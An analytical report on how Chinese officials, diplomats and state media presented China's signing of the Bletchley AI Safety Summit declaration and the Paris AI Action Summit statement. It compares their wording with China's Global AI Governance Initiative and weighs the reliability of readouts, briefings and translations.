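# How Chinese officials framed China's signing of the Bletchley and Paris AI declarations

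## The two declarations and the Chinese initiative behind the official language

China has signed two international declarations on artificial intelligence. The first, the Bletchley Declaration, addresses AI risk and was agreed by 28 countries and the European Union on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. The second, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement), came out of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Both are political commitments rather than treaties, and signing them creates no legal duty. Table.Media, in *AI summit in Paris* (2025), described the Paris text as non-binding.

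Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China at the opening plenary in Bletchley Park, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Zhang Guoqing, who spoke for China in Paris, ranked much higher. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced him in *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) as a vice premier, a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau and Xi Jinping's personal representative.

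Much of what Chinese officials said around the two signings draws on the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese statement of principles that Xi announced two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Officials repeated three of its claims. The first, on sovereignty, is that suppliers of AI must obey the laws of the countries they serve and must not use AI to interfere in those countries' affairs. The second, on development, is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that none should obstruct others. The third, on UN-centred governance, is that governments should work out international AI rules and institutions within the United Nations.

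### The Bletchley Declaration

The Declaration's central passage is about "frontier AI". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and for some narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The signatories traced the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. They wrote that these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. In the strongest sentence, they said there is "potential for serious,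 even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The signatories gave less attention to development. They noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. They also tied AI to health, education, food security and the UN Sustainable Development Goals, and referred to human rights three times.

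What they agreed to do was modest. Their agenda for frontier AI had two parts:

- to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them
- to build "respective risk-based policies" in each country, including evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise

The signatories also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, continue an inclusive global dialogue, and meet again in 2024. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

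Two features of the text made it easier for a government with its own regulatory system to accept. First, the signatories twice allowed for "national circumstances", once when discussing how countries might classify risks and once when acknowledging that their policies might differ. Second, they left the choice of venue open by saying that cooperation would run through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including future safety summits. The United Nations appears by name only in the title of the Sustainable Development Goals.

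The published Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of "countries represented", including China, rather than signatures. New Zealand added its name in October 2024. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending "agreed to" the Declaration, which is commonly described as signing it.

### The Paris statement

The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that by February 2025 the summits had moved from an exclusive focus on safety, at Bletchley Park and then at Seoul in May 2024, to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the February summit, wanted to convey optimism.

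The text supports this. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the first of six priorities is making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. The others cover open, ethical and trustworthy AI; innovation without market concentration; work and labour markets; environmental sustainability; and international coordination. The signatories stressed the urgency of helping developing countries build AI capacity. Founding members launched a platform for "public interest AI" to support shared data, models, computing power, training and finance. The statement also provides for an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs.

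In the first paragraph of the Paris declaration, the signatories endorsed open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves each state's own rules in place. The declaration refers to human rights throughout, as the Bletchley text does. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based", and they listed human rights law, humanitarian law, gender equality and linguistic diversity among the governance questions.

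The Paris declaration gives the United Nations a much larger role than the Bletchley declaration did. Signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both outlined in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) records that the General Assembly later adopted terms of reference for the two bodies. The Paris signatories also acknowledged work by the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the African Union, the G7 and the G20, and they named the 2025 World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, among the next milestones.

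Three sentences of the Paris statement deal with safety. In them, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments "launched there", and pledged to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency. The statement does not use the words "frontier", "misuse" or "catastrophic", or refer to losing control of AI.

Some of this weakening happened during drafting. An early version seen by the regulatory news service MLex committed governments to "clear monitoring" of progress on the earlier voluntary commitments, but the final text only notes them. It also drops a reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. In *Leaked*, the newsletter Transformer, which obtained a leaked text before publication, pointed to another omission. Governments had agreed in Seoul to identify thresholds at which the risks of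 frontier models would become severe, aiming to have proposals ready for Paris. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds and no plan for setting them.

The signatories also changed. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It includes 22 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, among them China, but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

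Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at the third forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, ambassador Zhang Jun asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document, under agenda items that ranged from sustainable development to biological weapons and cybercrime. The document is dated 30 October, two days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, judged the Initiative the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance in *AI Safety in China #4*.

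The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, devotes a paragraph to sovereignty. The English text says suppliers of AI products and services should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), also from the ministry, goes further in two places. It says suppliers must also accept the jurisdiction of the other country's laws (接受他国法律管辖), which the English omits. It also refers to using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) to manipulate opinion, rather than just "using AI technologies", which points more plainly at states that are ahead in AI.

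The Initiative says every state has the same right to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The Chinese text describes the obstruction of other countries as "malicious" (恶意), a word the English translation omits. The Initiative does not name any offenders. A 2025 World Internet Conference report, written mainly by a group of Beijing institutes, is a little more specific and complains of "some countries" that seek strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades.

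On safety, the same document calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of AI risk, with management stricter or looser depending on tier and category. Developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable and ensure that "AI always remains under human control". Governments should work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminal groups, and major powers in particular should be prudent about military AI.

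China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international body for AI, but the wording does not specify the body's powers or membership. Concordia AI found it unclear what sort of institution China had in mind. China also wants developing countries to have more representation and a greater voice.

Even at the start, China did not give the three claims equal weight in its own presentation. On the day of Xi's announcement, a ministry spokesperson listed the Initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The list included equality, opposition to exclusive groups, risk-based testing, the UN and help for developing countries. It omitted the paragraph on suppliers and sovereignty, although the spokesperson did ask for "full respect for policies and practices among countries".

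### What the texts share

| Principle in the Initiative | Bletchley Declaration | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers respect sovereignty and obey local law | Absent | Absent |
| Equal right of all countries to develop and use AI | Absent | Absent |
| No exclusive groups or supply-chain barriers | Absent | Absent |
| Help for developing countries | Present, briefly | Present, prominently |
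| Open-source sharing | Absent | Present |
| AI under human control | Present, as "issues of control" | Absent |
| Testing and policy based on risk | Present | Absent |
| Joint action against misuse | Present | Absent |
| A UN institution for AI | Absent | In part: a dialogue and a scientific panel |

The Initiative's safety provisions overlap with the Bletchley declaration, and its provisions on development, open technology and the UN overlap with the Paris declaration. A Chinese official could therefore sign either text and truthfully point to common ground with the Initiative.

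The first three rows have no equivalent in either declaration, only similar phrases, so when Chinese officials spoke of sovereignty or obstruction, they were adding to the texts they had signed. "National circumstances" at Bletchley and the Paris principle that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" protect a government's freedom to set its own policy, but neither phrase puts a duty on foreign suppliers. The Paris signatories' goal to "narrow the inequalities" in AI is about capacity, and a country can accept it while restricting chip exports. Their line on market concentration is about markets, while the Initiative's complaint about monopolies concerns states that use them against other states.

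Some of the declarations' content is also missing from the Initiative. Both declarations contain repeated commitments to human rights. The Initiative's English text never uses the term; its nearest equivalents are the "rights and interests of humanity" and a list of common values that includes democracy and freedom. It addresses frontier AI and catastrophic harm only through a general reference to "unpredictable risks".

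The overlap is also weak evidence that Chinese negotiators shaped the Paris declaration, because language on capacity-building and digital divides is common in UN documents and suits many governments.

### How to read Chinese official sources

The most direct evidence of what China said about the signings is a speech by the head of its delegation. Such a speech carries more weight the higher the speaker's rank, so Zhang's words in Paris count for more than Wu's at Bletchley Park. Often, though, the public gets only a readout, a summary of the speech by the government or the state news agency. A readout reliably shows what the authorities wanted on record, but it is poor evidence of what the speaker left out, because an editor may have cut parts of the speech. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), the account of Zhang's speech on the State Council's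 website, is a readout.

Foreign Ministry briefings carry the ministry's position, but a spokesperson's answer to a reporter ranks below a formal statement in the ministry's name. Commentary in state media usually ranks lower still. According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), a guide based on the work of former CIA analyst Alice Miller, a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the party's Central Committee, but an article there by a named scholar does not, nor does the *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid from the same publisher.

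Coverage of the Paris signing shows the difference. Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) kept close to the statement's wording, including "human rights-based". Three days after the signing, China Daily (2025) attributed to analysts the view that the absence of the United States had given Xi's Initiative "greater relevance". The article is good evidence of how a state newspaper presented the signing to English-speaking readers, but it does not establish why the government signed.

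Translation adds a further difficulty. The political scientist Sabine Mokry, in *What's Lost in Translation?*, compared 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official English versions and found differences in more than half. Substantive differences changed the intentions China signalled in 91 per cent of cases, and the Chinese text was usually more detailed. The jurisdiction phrase missing from the English Initiative fits that pattern. However, the English can sometimes be closer to what diplomats conveyed to foreign governments because, as Bell (2022) pointed out in *'Translators and traitors'*, the ministry writes its Chinese statements more for readers at home.

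## Bletchley Park, November 2023

Wu Zhaohui spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, sharing the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who announced the Bletchley Declaration. In the parts of his speech that reporters quoted, Wu said all countries had an equal right to develop AI, but he didn't mention sovereignty or the United Nations. China's ambassador in London mentioned both in a newspaper article ten days later. Neither that article nor Xinhua's readout of Wu's speech mentions that China had signed a declaration.

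### What Wu told the plenary

No complete transcript of Wu's speech has come to light, so any account of it rests on excerpts. Reporters each quoted a few sentences from an official English translation. The Global Times, in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), reported that the science ministry had put the speech on its website the same day. But the passage it took from the website matches Xinhua's readout almost word for word, so the ministry may have posted only a summary.

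The excerpts also differ from one another. The Reuters journalists Coulter, Sandle and James quoted Wu as offering to contribute to an international mechanism with "global participation in governance framework". In ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, the same sentence has "broad participation and governance framework based on wide consensus". Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported his appeal for open-source technology as a wish for "open platforms". Small differences in the English wording are weak evidence.

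Wu was frank about AI's faults. Chan and Lawless (2023), in *Nations pledge to work together to contain ‘catastrophic’ risks of artificial intelligence*, quoted him as saying that AI is "uncertain, unexplainable and lacks transparency" and brings risks in "ethics, safety, privacy and fairness". According to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), he proposed a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and said governments should ensure that "AI always remains under human control". These remarks were his closest to the Declaration, but his list of risks was milder, and none of the quoted sentences refers to catastrophic harm, cyberattacks or biotechnology.

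The rest of the excerpts are about who gets to develop AI and who makes the rules. In the translation that Coulter and colleagues used, Wu said that "equal rights to develop and use AI" belong to all countries, "regardless of their size and scale". He called for countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies to the public on open-source terms. ITPro also quoted him asking for a greater voice for developing countries and help closing the gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it.

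Nearly all of this came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wu mentioned in the speech. His lines on testing and human control repeat its wording, and his remark that AI governance is a common task bearing on the future of humanity comes from the opening paragraph of its English text. RTHK also quoted Wu as promising AI for the benefit of all "on the condition of ensuring social security". That phrase comes from the Initiative too, where the Chinese is 社会安全, meaning the safety of society rather than welfare payments.

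The excerpts do not include an important part of the development claim, the complaint about countries that obstruct others. Reporters were looking for signs of US–Chinese friction that day and would probably have quoted such a line, so Wu may well have left it out, though a full transcript could show otherwise.

Wu took a side in a dispute over open source. Chan and Lawless wrote that Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, told reporters that countries at the summit disagreed about it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that anybody can adapt an openly released system for malicious purposes. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a roundtable on unpredictable advances in frontier AI, also raised doubts. In summing up, he asked whether the open-source model could continue for large systems, given the risk of misuse. Zeng was reporting his group's discussion,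 not Chinese policy, but his remarks make it hard to treat Wu's position as one that Chinese experts shared.

### Xinhua's readout

Before Wu spoke, state television reported that he would promote the Initiative and reflect the concerns of the Global South (cited in Xing, 2023, *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England*). CGTN (2023), China's English-language state broadcaster, reported that China was taking part "as a developing country".

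Xinhua's 1 November readout keeps to this theme. According to Xinhua, the delegation promoted the Initiative, planned bilateral talks, and considered the summit an important platform for dialogue. The delegation urged other countries to increase the representation of developing countries and to give development and security equal weight. Xinhua also listed three of Xi's broader foreign-policy programmes that China wanted to carry out with other countries: the Global Development, Security and Civilization Initiatives.

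Xinhua's readout reported that China had brought its own plan to the safety summit, but not that it had joined 27 other countries in a statement about catastrophic harm. It did not mention the Declaration, sovereignty or the UN. It also left out much of what Wu had said, reducing the equal right to develop and use AI to a general principle of "equality and mutual benefit". Instead of open source, testing by risk level and human control, it mentioned only a call for stronger "technology risk management and control".

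Timing is a poor explanation for the omission. The China Daily article *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reported that delegates had agreed the text before the summit opened. Xinhua may have worked from material prepared in advance, or its editors may have thought the Initiative mattered more. The readout does not show which explanation is right.

The science ministry was no more forthcoming two days later. Reuters reported in *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023) that Wu had also attended the closed ministerial meeting on 2 November, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. The ministry confirmed his attendance and referred questions about the meeting's arrangements and outcomes to the British government. It declined to say why China had not agreed to that day's proposal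 on testing AI models, although Wu had called for a testing system the day before. Reuters did not report what China objected to or whether Britain had asked it to join.

### Ambassador Zheng's article

The fullest official statement after the summit came from Zheng Zeguang, China's ambassador in London. In *We will work with global community on AI*, which appeared in The Times on 11 November and was later published in full by the Foreign Ministry, Zheng (2023) described China as "an advanced AI power", with more than 4,300 AI companies and an industry worth over 500 billion yuan (about £56 billion). CGTN had called China a "developing country". The two descriptions are compatible, but CGTN's supports demands for a larger voice for poorer states, while Zheng's supports China's demand for a place among the countries that set the rules.

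Zheng then went through the Initiative's proposals under the headings of development, security and governance. His second proposal was that those who provide AI products and services to other countries must respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". He left out the Initiative's next sentence, on manipulation and interference, so British readers saw the demand that suppliers obey local law without the accusation that usually accompanies it.

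On development, Zheng wrote that China opposes "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from advancing AI", a complaint that Wu left out, as far as the excerpts show. Zheng referred to equality only in general terms, whereas Wu had stated the equal right. Zheng ended his list with a greater voice for developing countries and support for discussions within the UN on an international AI institution.

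Zheng's only comment on the summit was that leading players, including China, had used it to put forward their positions. He did not mention that the governments there had agreed on a text. The article is better evidence of official wording than the excerpts from Wu's speech, because Zheng published it in full, in English and under his own name. However, he wrote it for a British audience and may have chosen his emphasis accordingly.

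### How state media covered the signing

Chinese news outlets reported the signing openly. The Global Times put it in a headline on 2 November and wrote in its first sentence that the signatories saw a "catastrophic risk to humanity". On the same day, Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明*, republished from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, named China in its headline as one of the 28 signatories. The report explained what frontier AI meant and described the signatories' concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It added that the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin had recently joined a warning that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

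The English-language papers relied on foreign sources to report the signing. The Global Times cited the Guardian. Gale and Xing gave the signing one paragraph, attributed the information to the British technology department, and did not name China as a signatory. The Global Times and Huanqiu repeated the language of the readout when describing China's own position. The same article could therefore mention both the Declaration and the Initiative without any Chinese official explaining how the two fitted together.

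Li Zonghui, a legal scholar, predicted in an interview with the Global Times that people would one day look back on the Declaration as the origin of international AI governance. He also said China could speak for the Global South and offer an alternative to Western regulation. In the same article, Qin An, from a Chinese police-law society, complained of a "small circle" of US allies working against China. He was responding to the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, who had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Qin objected to the guest list for the second day but did not criticize the Declaration itself.

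*Bletchley Declaration* (Naderi, 2023), an opinion article for CGTN, was the warmest account. It called the summit a turning point and quoted Wu on equal rights. The article is weak evidence of what officials thought, because Naderi is a journalist based in London and CGTN noted that the views were his own.

The argument that the UN is the right venue appeared in the Chinese-language Global Times about ten days after the summit. Cui and Chen (2023), in *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*, attributed it to Zeng Yi, who had attended the signing. Zeng granted that the meeting had not been only for Western countries, but said the UN was the only really suitable platform for the broadest and most inclusive AI governance. The editors used part of his remark as a subheading, and the reporters quoted the Initiative's clause on a UN institution just before it. That shows the newspaper wanted readers to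 notice the point, but Zeng is a scientist on a national advisory committee, and his opinion is not a government statement. He also hoped that at least 40 countries would be invited to the next summit. The commentary *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also criticised the summit's limited inclusivity, so complaints about the guest list were not unique to China.

In another interview in the article, Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explained the Declaration's "unintended issues of control" as hallucination, in which a model trained on flawed data produces false statements that people believe. This is much narrower than the alignment problem the signatories had described. Liang Huaixin, an international relations scholar also interviewed in the article, wanted rules to address AI platforms that Western countries control or have "captured".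 His remark comes closest to the sovereignty claim in the state-media reports.

### Where the three claims appear

| Text | Sovereignty claim | Development claim | UN-centred governance | China's signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's quoted remarks, 1 November | Absent | Equal right stated; nothing on obstruction | Absent; an "international mechanism" with no named venue | Absent |
| Xinhua readout, 1 November | Absent | General principle of equality only | Absent; a mechanism with "universal participation" | Absent |
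| Global Times, 2 November | Absent | No equal right; complaint about a "small circle" | Absent | In the headline |
| Huanqiu, 2 November | Absent | General principle of equality, from the readout | Absent | In the headline |
| Naderi, 4 November | Absent | Equal right, quoting Wu | Absent | Present |
| Cui and Chen, about 11 November | Absent, apart from Liang's complaint | Absent | Present, from Zeng and the Initiative | Signing reported; China not named as a signatory |
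| Zheng, 11 November | Present | Opposition to obstruction; no equal right stated | Present | Absent |

The documents around Wu's speech mention sovereignty, but his reported words do not. He referred his audience to the Initiative, which contains the claim, and he could have made it himself in a passage that nobody quoted. But Xinhua's report does not mention it either, though its editors had every reason to keep a point of official doctrine. Its absence from both Xinhua's and foreign reporters' separate selections makes it more likely that Wu did not dwell on sovereignty, but does not prove it.

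Xinhua's Chinese wording, which Huanqiu reproduced, calls for an international mechanism with 普遍参与, or universal participation. That description fits the UN well, and a meeting of 28 countries falls short of it. But the wording, like the Declaration, does not specify a venue, so it gave Wu's hosts nothing to object to.

### Three contemporary readings

The dispute over chips was the background to all three readings. On 17 October, the day before Xi announced the Initiative, the US Commerce Department tightened its year-old restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) reported that the new rules covered Nvidia's H800 and A800 chips and put heavy pressure on Chinese developers, many of whom relied on Nvidia. China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition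 and the market economy.

In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that Wu's line on the right to develop AI alluded to the chip controls. He also pointed to Wu's defence of open release, which benefits China and which some in the West were beginning to abandon.

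The first part of this reading is plausible but unproven. Wu's quoted words do not mention chips, exports or the United States, and the phrase "regardless of their size and scale" fits small developing countries better than it fits China. Henshall put "all nations have the right" to develop AI in quotation marks, but the sentence is a Reuters paraphrase and omits the word "equal". The Initiative that Wu was promoting gives Drexel some support, because it links the equal right directly to a protest against coercive measures and supply-chain barriers. The October 2023 rules can hardly have inspired that protest, since Xi announced the Initiative a day after they came out, but the original 2022 controls could have.

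Drexel's point about open source is better supported, because Wu made the appeal openly. However, ITPro noted that Meta, an American company, wanted the same thing, so the issue did not neatly divide the two countries.

Drexel also doubted that the summit would lead to cooperation. The United States had declared "something close to economic war on China", he said, and American diplomats complained that Beijing put its rivalry with Washington ahead of shared problems such as climate change. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, disagreed. He told Henshall that rivals can cooperate on a common interest without repairing the whole relationship, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

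The events at Bletchley Park partly support Trager. Two governments in the middle of a trade conflict accepted the same description of the dangers, and Wu's calls for testing and human control show some overlap in substance. But the treaty created binding obligations and the Declaration created none, so the signing shows only that the two governments could agree on a text that did not bind them. China did not join the next day's more specific proposal on model testing. Drexel could cite this as support, but it is weak evidence that China was unwilling to cooperate, because China's reasons are not known.

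Concordia AI claimed more modestly that China's active participation and its signing showed an "appetite in China to engage globally on AI issues". Concordia had an interest in this conclusion, since its chief executive attended the summit and it works to promote such engagement, but the evidence supports its claim well. China sent Foreign Ministry officials along with Wu, according to Huanqiu, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tencent and Alibaba also took part. Wu stayed for a second day, although his hosts did not publicly acknowledge him that day. Xinhua also presented the trip as a search for dialogue.

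## From Bletchley to Paris, February 2025

Fifteen months after Bletchley Park, China signed the Paris statement, and this time its Foreign Ministry commented on the signature. On 12 February 2025, the day after the summit closed, spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that signing "shows our positive attitude" toward the development and governance of AI. He also said, incorrectly, that the statement praised China. No serving official made the sovereignty claim in the published records of remarks around the summit, and part of the development claim came up only when a reporter asked about the United States.

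### China's steps in 2024

On 6 May 2024, during Xi Jinping's state visit to France, Xi and Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI, in which China said it was willing to attend the summit France would host in 2025 and to help prepare it. In the Chinese text, which the Shanghai news site Kankanews published in full, the two countries also welcomed international efforts on AI development and safety, including the Bletchley Declaration. France may have proposed that sentence, but Xi put his name to it, so it carries more authority than anything Chinese officials had said about Bletchley in November 2023. In state media, Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) left Bletchley out, while Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) ended by noting that China had signed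 the Declaration.

The two governments made only a mild appeal to sovereignty in their joint declaration, saying that international cooperation was important for security, stability and respect for "sovereignty and fundamental rights". The declaration puts no duty on foreign AI suppliers and, unlike the Global AI Governance Initiative, mentions sovereignty alongside rights. The governments promised to build on UN work, such as the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and to help developing countries build AI capacity. They did not mention an equal right to develop AI.

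Two weeks later, at the AI Seoul Summit, China signed neither the leaders' Seoul Declaration nor the next day's ministerial statement. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, so little can be inferred from its absence from the leaders' declaration.

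China took part in the ministerial talks at the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign the resulting statement, The Independent reported. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with a list of ministers that includes none from China. The ministers planned thresholds for severe risk and agreed to write joint guidelines for testing, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China had also stayed out of the testing proposal on the second day at Bletchley Park. Both times it attended the meeting but did not join the more specific commitment, and its reasons are not public.

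China put more effort into the United Nations. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to use AI. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) presented the decision as a sign of China's "pivotal role". In September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, addressed what he called the UN's first high-level meeting on the subject, and his ministry published the remarks as *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). Chinese officials could therefore cite a UN achievement of their own by the time of the Paris summit.

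### Zhang Guoqing, not Ding Xuexiang

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China in Paris, although the news agency AFP had expected another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang. On 4 February, AFP's *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) listed Ding with Vance and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as the most prominent guests. The report cited a French diplomatic source for Vance's attendance but gave none for Ding's. On 7 February the Foreign Ministry announced that Zhang would go, as Chen and Goh reported for Reuters that day. The ministry did not mention Ding, so it is unclear whether Beijing changed its plans or AFP was misinformed.

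Zhang clearly outranked the head of China's Bletchley delegation. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* pointed out that a vice minister had led that delegation, without the title of Xi's special representative. The higher rank partly reflects who else went to Paris. Heads of state and government attended, and the United States sent its vice president, so a vice minister would have looked out of place. Still, Zhang's title tied the visit to Xi personally. In Xinhua's account of Macron's meeting with Zhang on 10 February, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative.

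Zhang is responsible for industry, information technology and work safety, and his record on AI is mostly about manufacturing. In April 2024, on one of the inspection tours Geopolitechs listed, he visited the robot maker EFORT, the carmaker Chery and the AI company iFLYTEK, and called for the "deep integration of AI with manufacturing". As mayor of Tianjin in 2018, he had urged two universities to turn the work of their AI institutes into products.

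Geopolitechs called Zhang a "pro-AI industry official" but left open what choosing him meant. The simplest reading is that Beijing saw the summit as a meeting about using AI and building an industry, as Macron had also presented it. But an official's portfolio is weak evidence of intent, and Zhang's responsibility for work safety covers workplace accidents, not the risks of AI models.

### Lin Jian's briefing

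On the day of the announcement, a China Daily reporter asked what China expected from the summit. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025* (2025), spokesperson Lin Jian began his answer with the Initiative and the May 2024 declaration with France. He said Zhang's trip would carry out what the two presidents had agreed and show China's "responsible attitude as a major country in the field of AI".

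Lin then named a specific aim, "actively advancing the implementation of the U.N. Global Digital Compact". This was the clearest support for UN-centred governance that a serving Chinese official gave around the summit. It was also a safe aim to announce, because negotiators had probably already settled the matter. The Council of the European Union had circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to its delegations that same day as a text ready for adoption, and the final version contains a commitment to the Compact's two AI bodies.

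He also pointed to a venue besides the UN, inviting countries to the 2025 World AI Conference in China to help shape a governance framework "based on broad consensus".

In the ministry's English version of the transcript, Lin spoke of China's commitment to the "development and security of AI", while Geopolitechs translated the same passage as "development and safety". The Chinese word 安全 can mean either, so the word "security" in official translations is weak evidence that China was retreating from the safety language of Bletchley.

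### What Zhang told the summit

Zhang spoke on 10 February. According to Xinhua's readout, which is the public record of his speech, he said China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the achievements of AI. He mentioned Xi's Initiative and called on governments to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

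The readout is blander than the excerpts from Wu's speech at Bletchley Park. Wu listed AI's faults and asserted an equal right to develop and use it. Xinhua does not report Zhang mentioning that right, sovereignty, obstruction by other countries, the UN or any particular danger of AI. Zhang may have covered some of these in passages that Xinhua's editors cut. Xinhua, a state agency, chose everything known from Zhang's speech, while foreign reporters chose most of the known quotations from Wu, so the comparison shows only that Beijing wanted a mild version on record in Paris.

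This time the readout reported a signing, unlike Xinhua's 2023 readout. A separate paragraph said that leaders and representatives "from more than 30 countries" jointly signed the statement, but the published list has 58 countries. Xinhua also used the figure of more than 30 in a photo caption for the leaders who posed with Zhang, so it may have counted the people in the picture rather than the signatories.

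### Guo's account and the text

Guo gave the fullest official account two days after the speech, in reply to the state broadcaster CCTV. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), he repeats the main points of Zhang's speech and then says the statement "spoke highly of China's effort" to get the capacity-building resolution through the General Assembly.

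All three versions of the Paris statement cited here name China only in the list of signatories. In the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories are "acknowledging existing multilateral initiatives on AI", the first of which is "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions", in the plural and with no sponsor named. The Élysée's English version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same wording. The Élysée's French translation, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), uses the cooler *prenant acte* ("taking note").

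"Spoke highly" is the ministry's English, and Guo may have used a weaker expression in Chinese. His account would still be inaccurate, because he credited China by name and the signatories did not. He could fairly have said that they acknowledged General Assembly resolutions, which include the one China led. He may also have confused delegates' praise in Paris with the text they signed, since his previous sentence was about praise from participants.

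Guo's claim that the statement mentioned the World AI Conference as an "AI milestone" was better supported. The signatories listed it among four "next AI milestones", along with a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics and the AI for Good summit. But "milestones" here meant upcoming events, which the French version calls *échéances* (upcoming dates). The signatories named Thailand and UNESCO as hosts of the ethics forum but did not name China as host of the conference.

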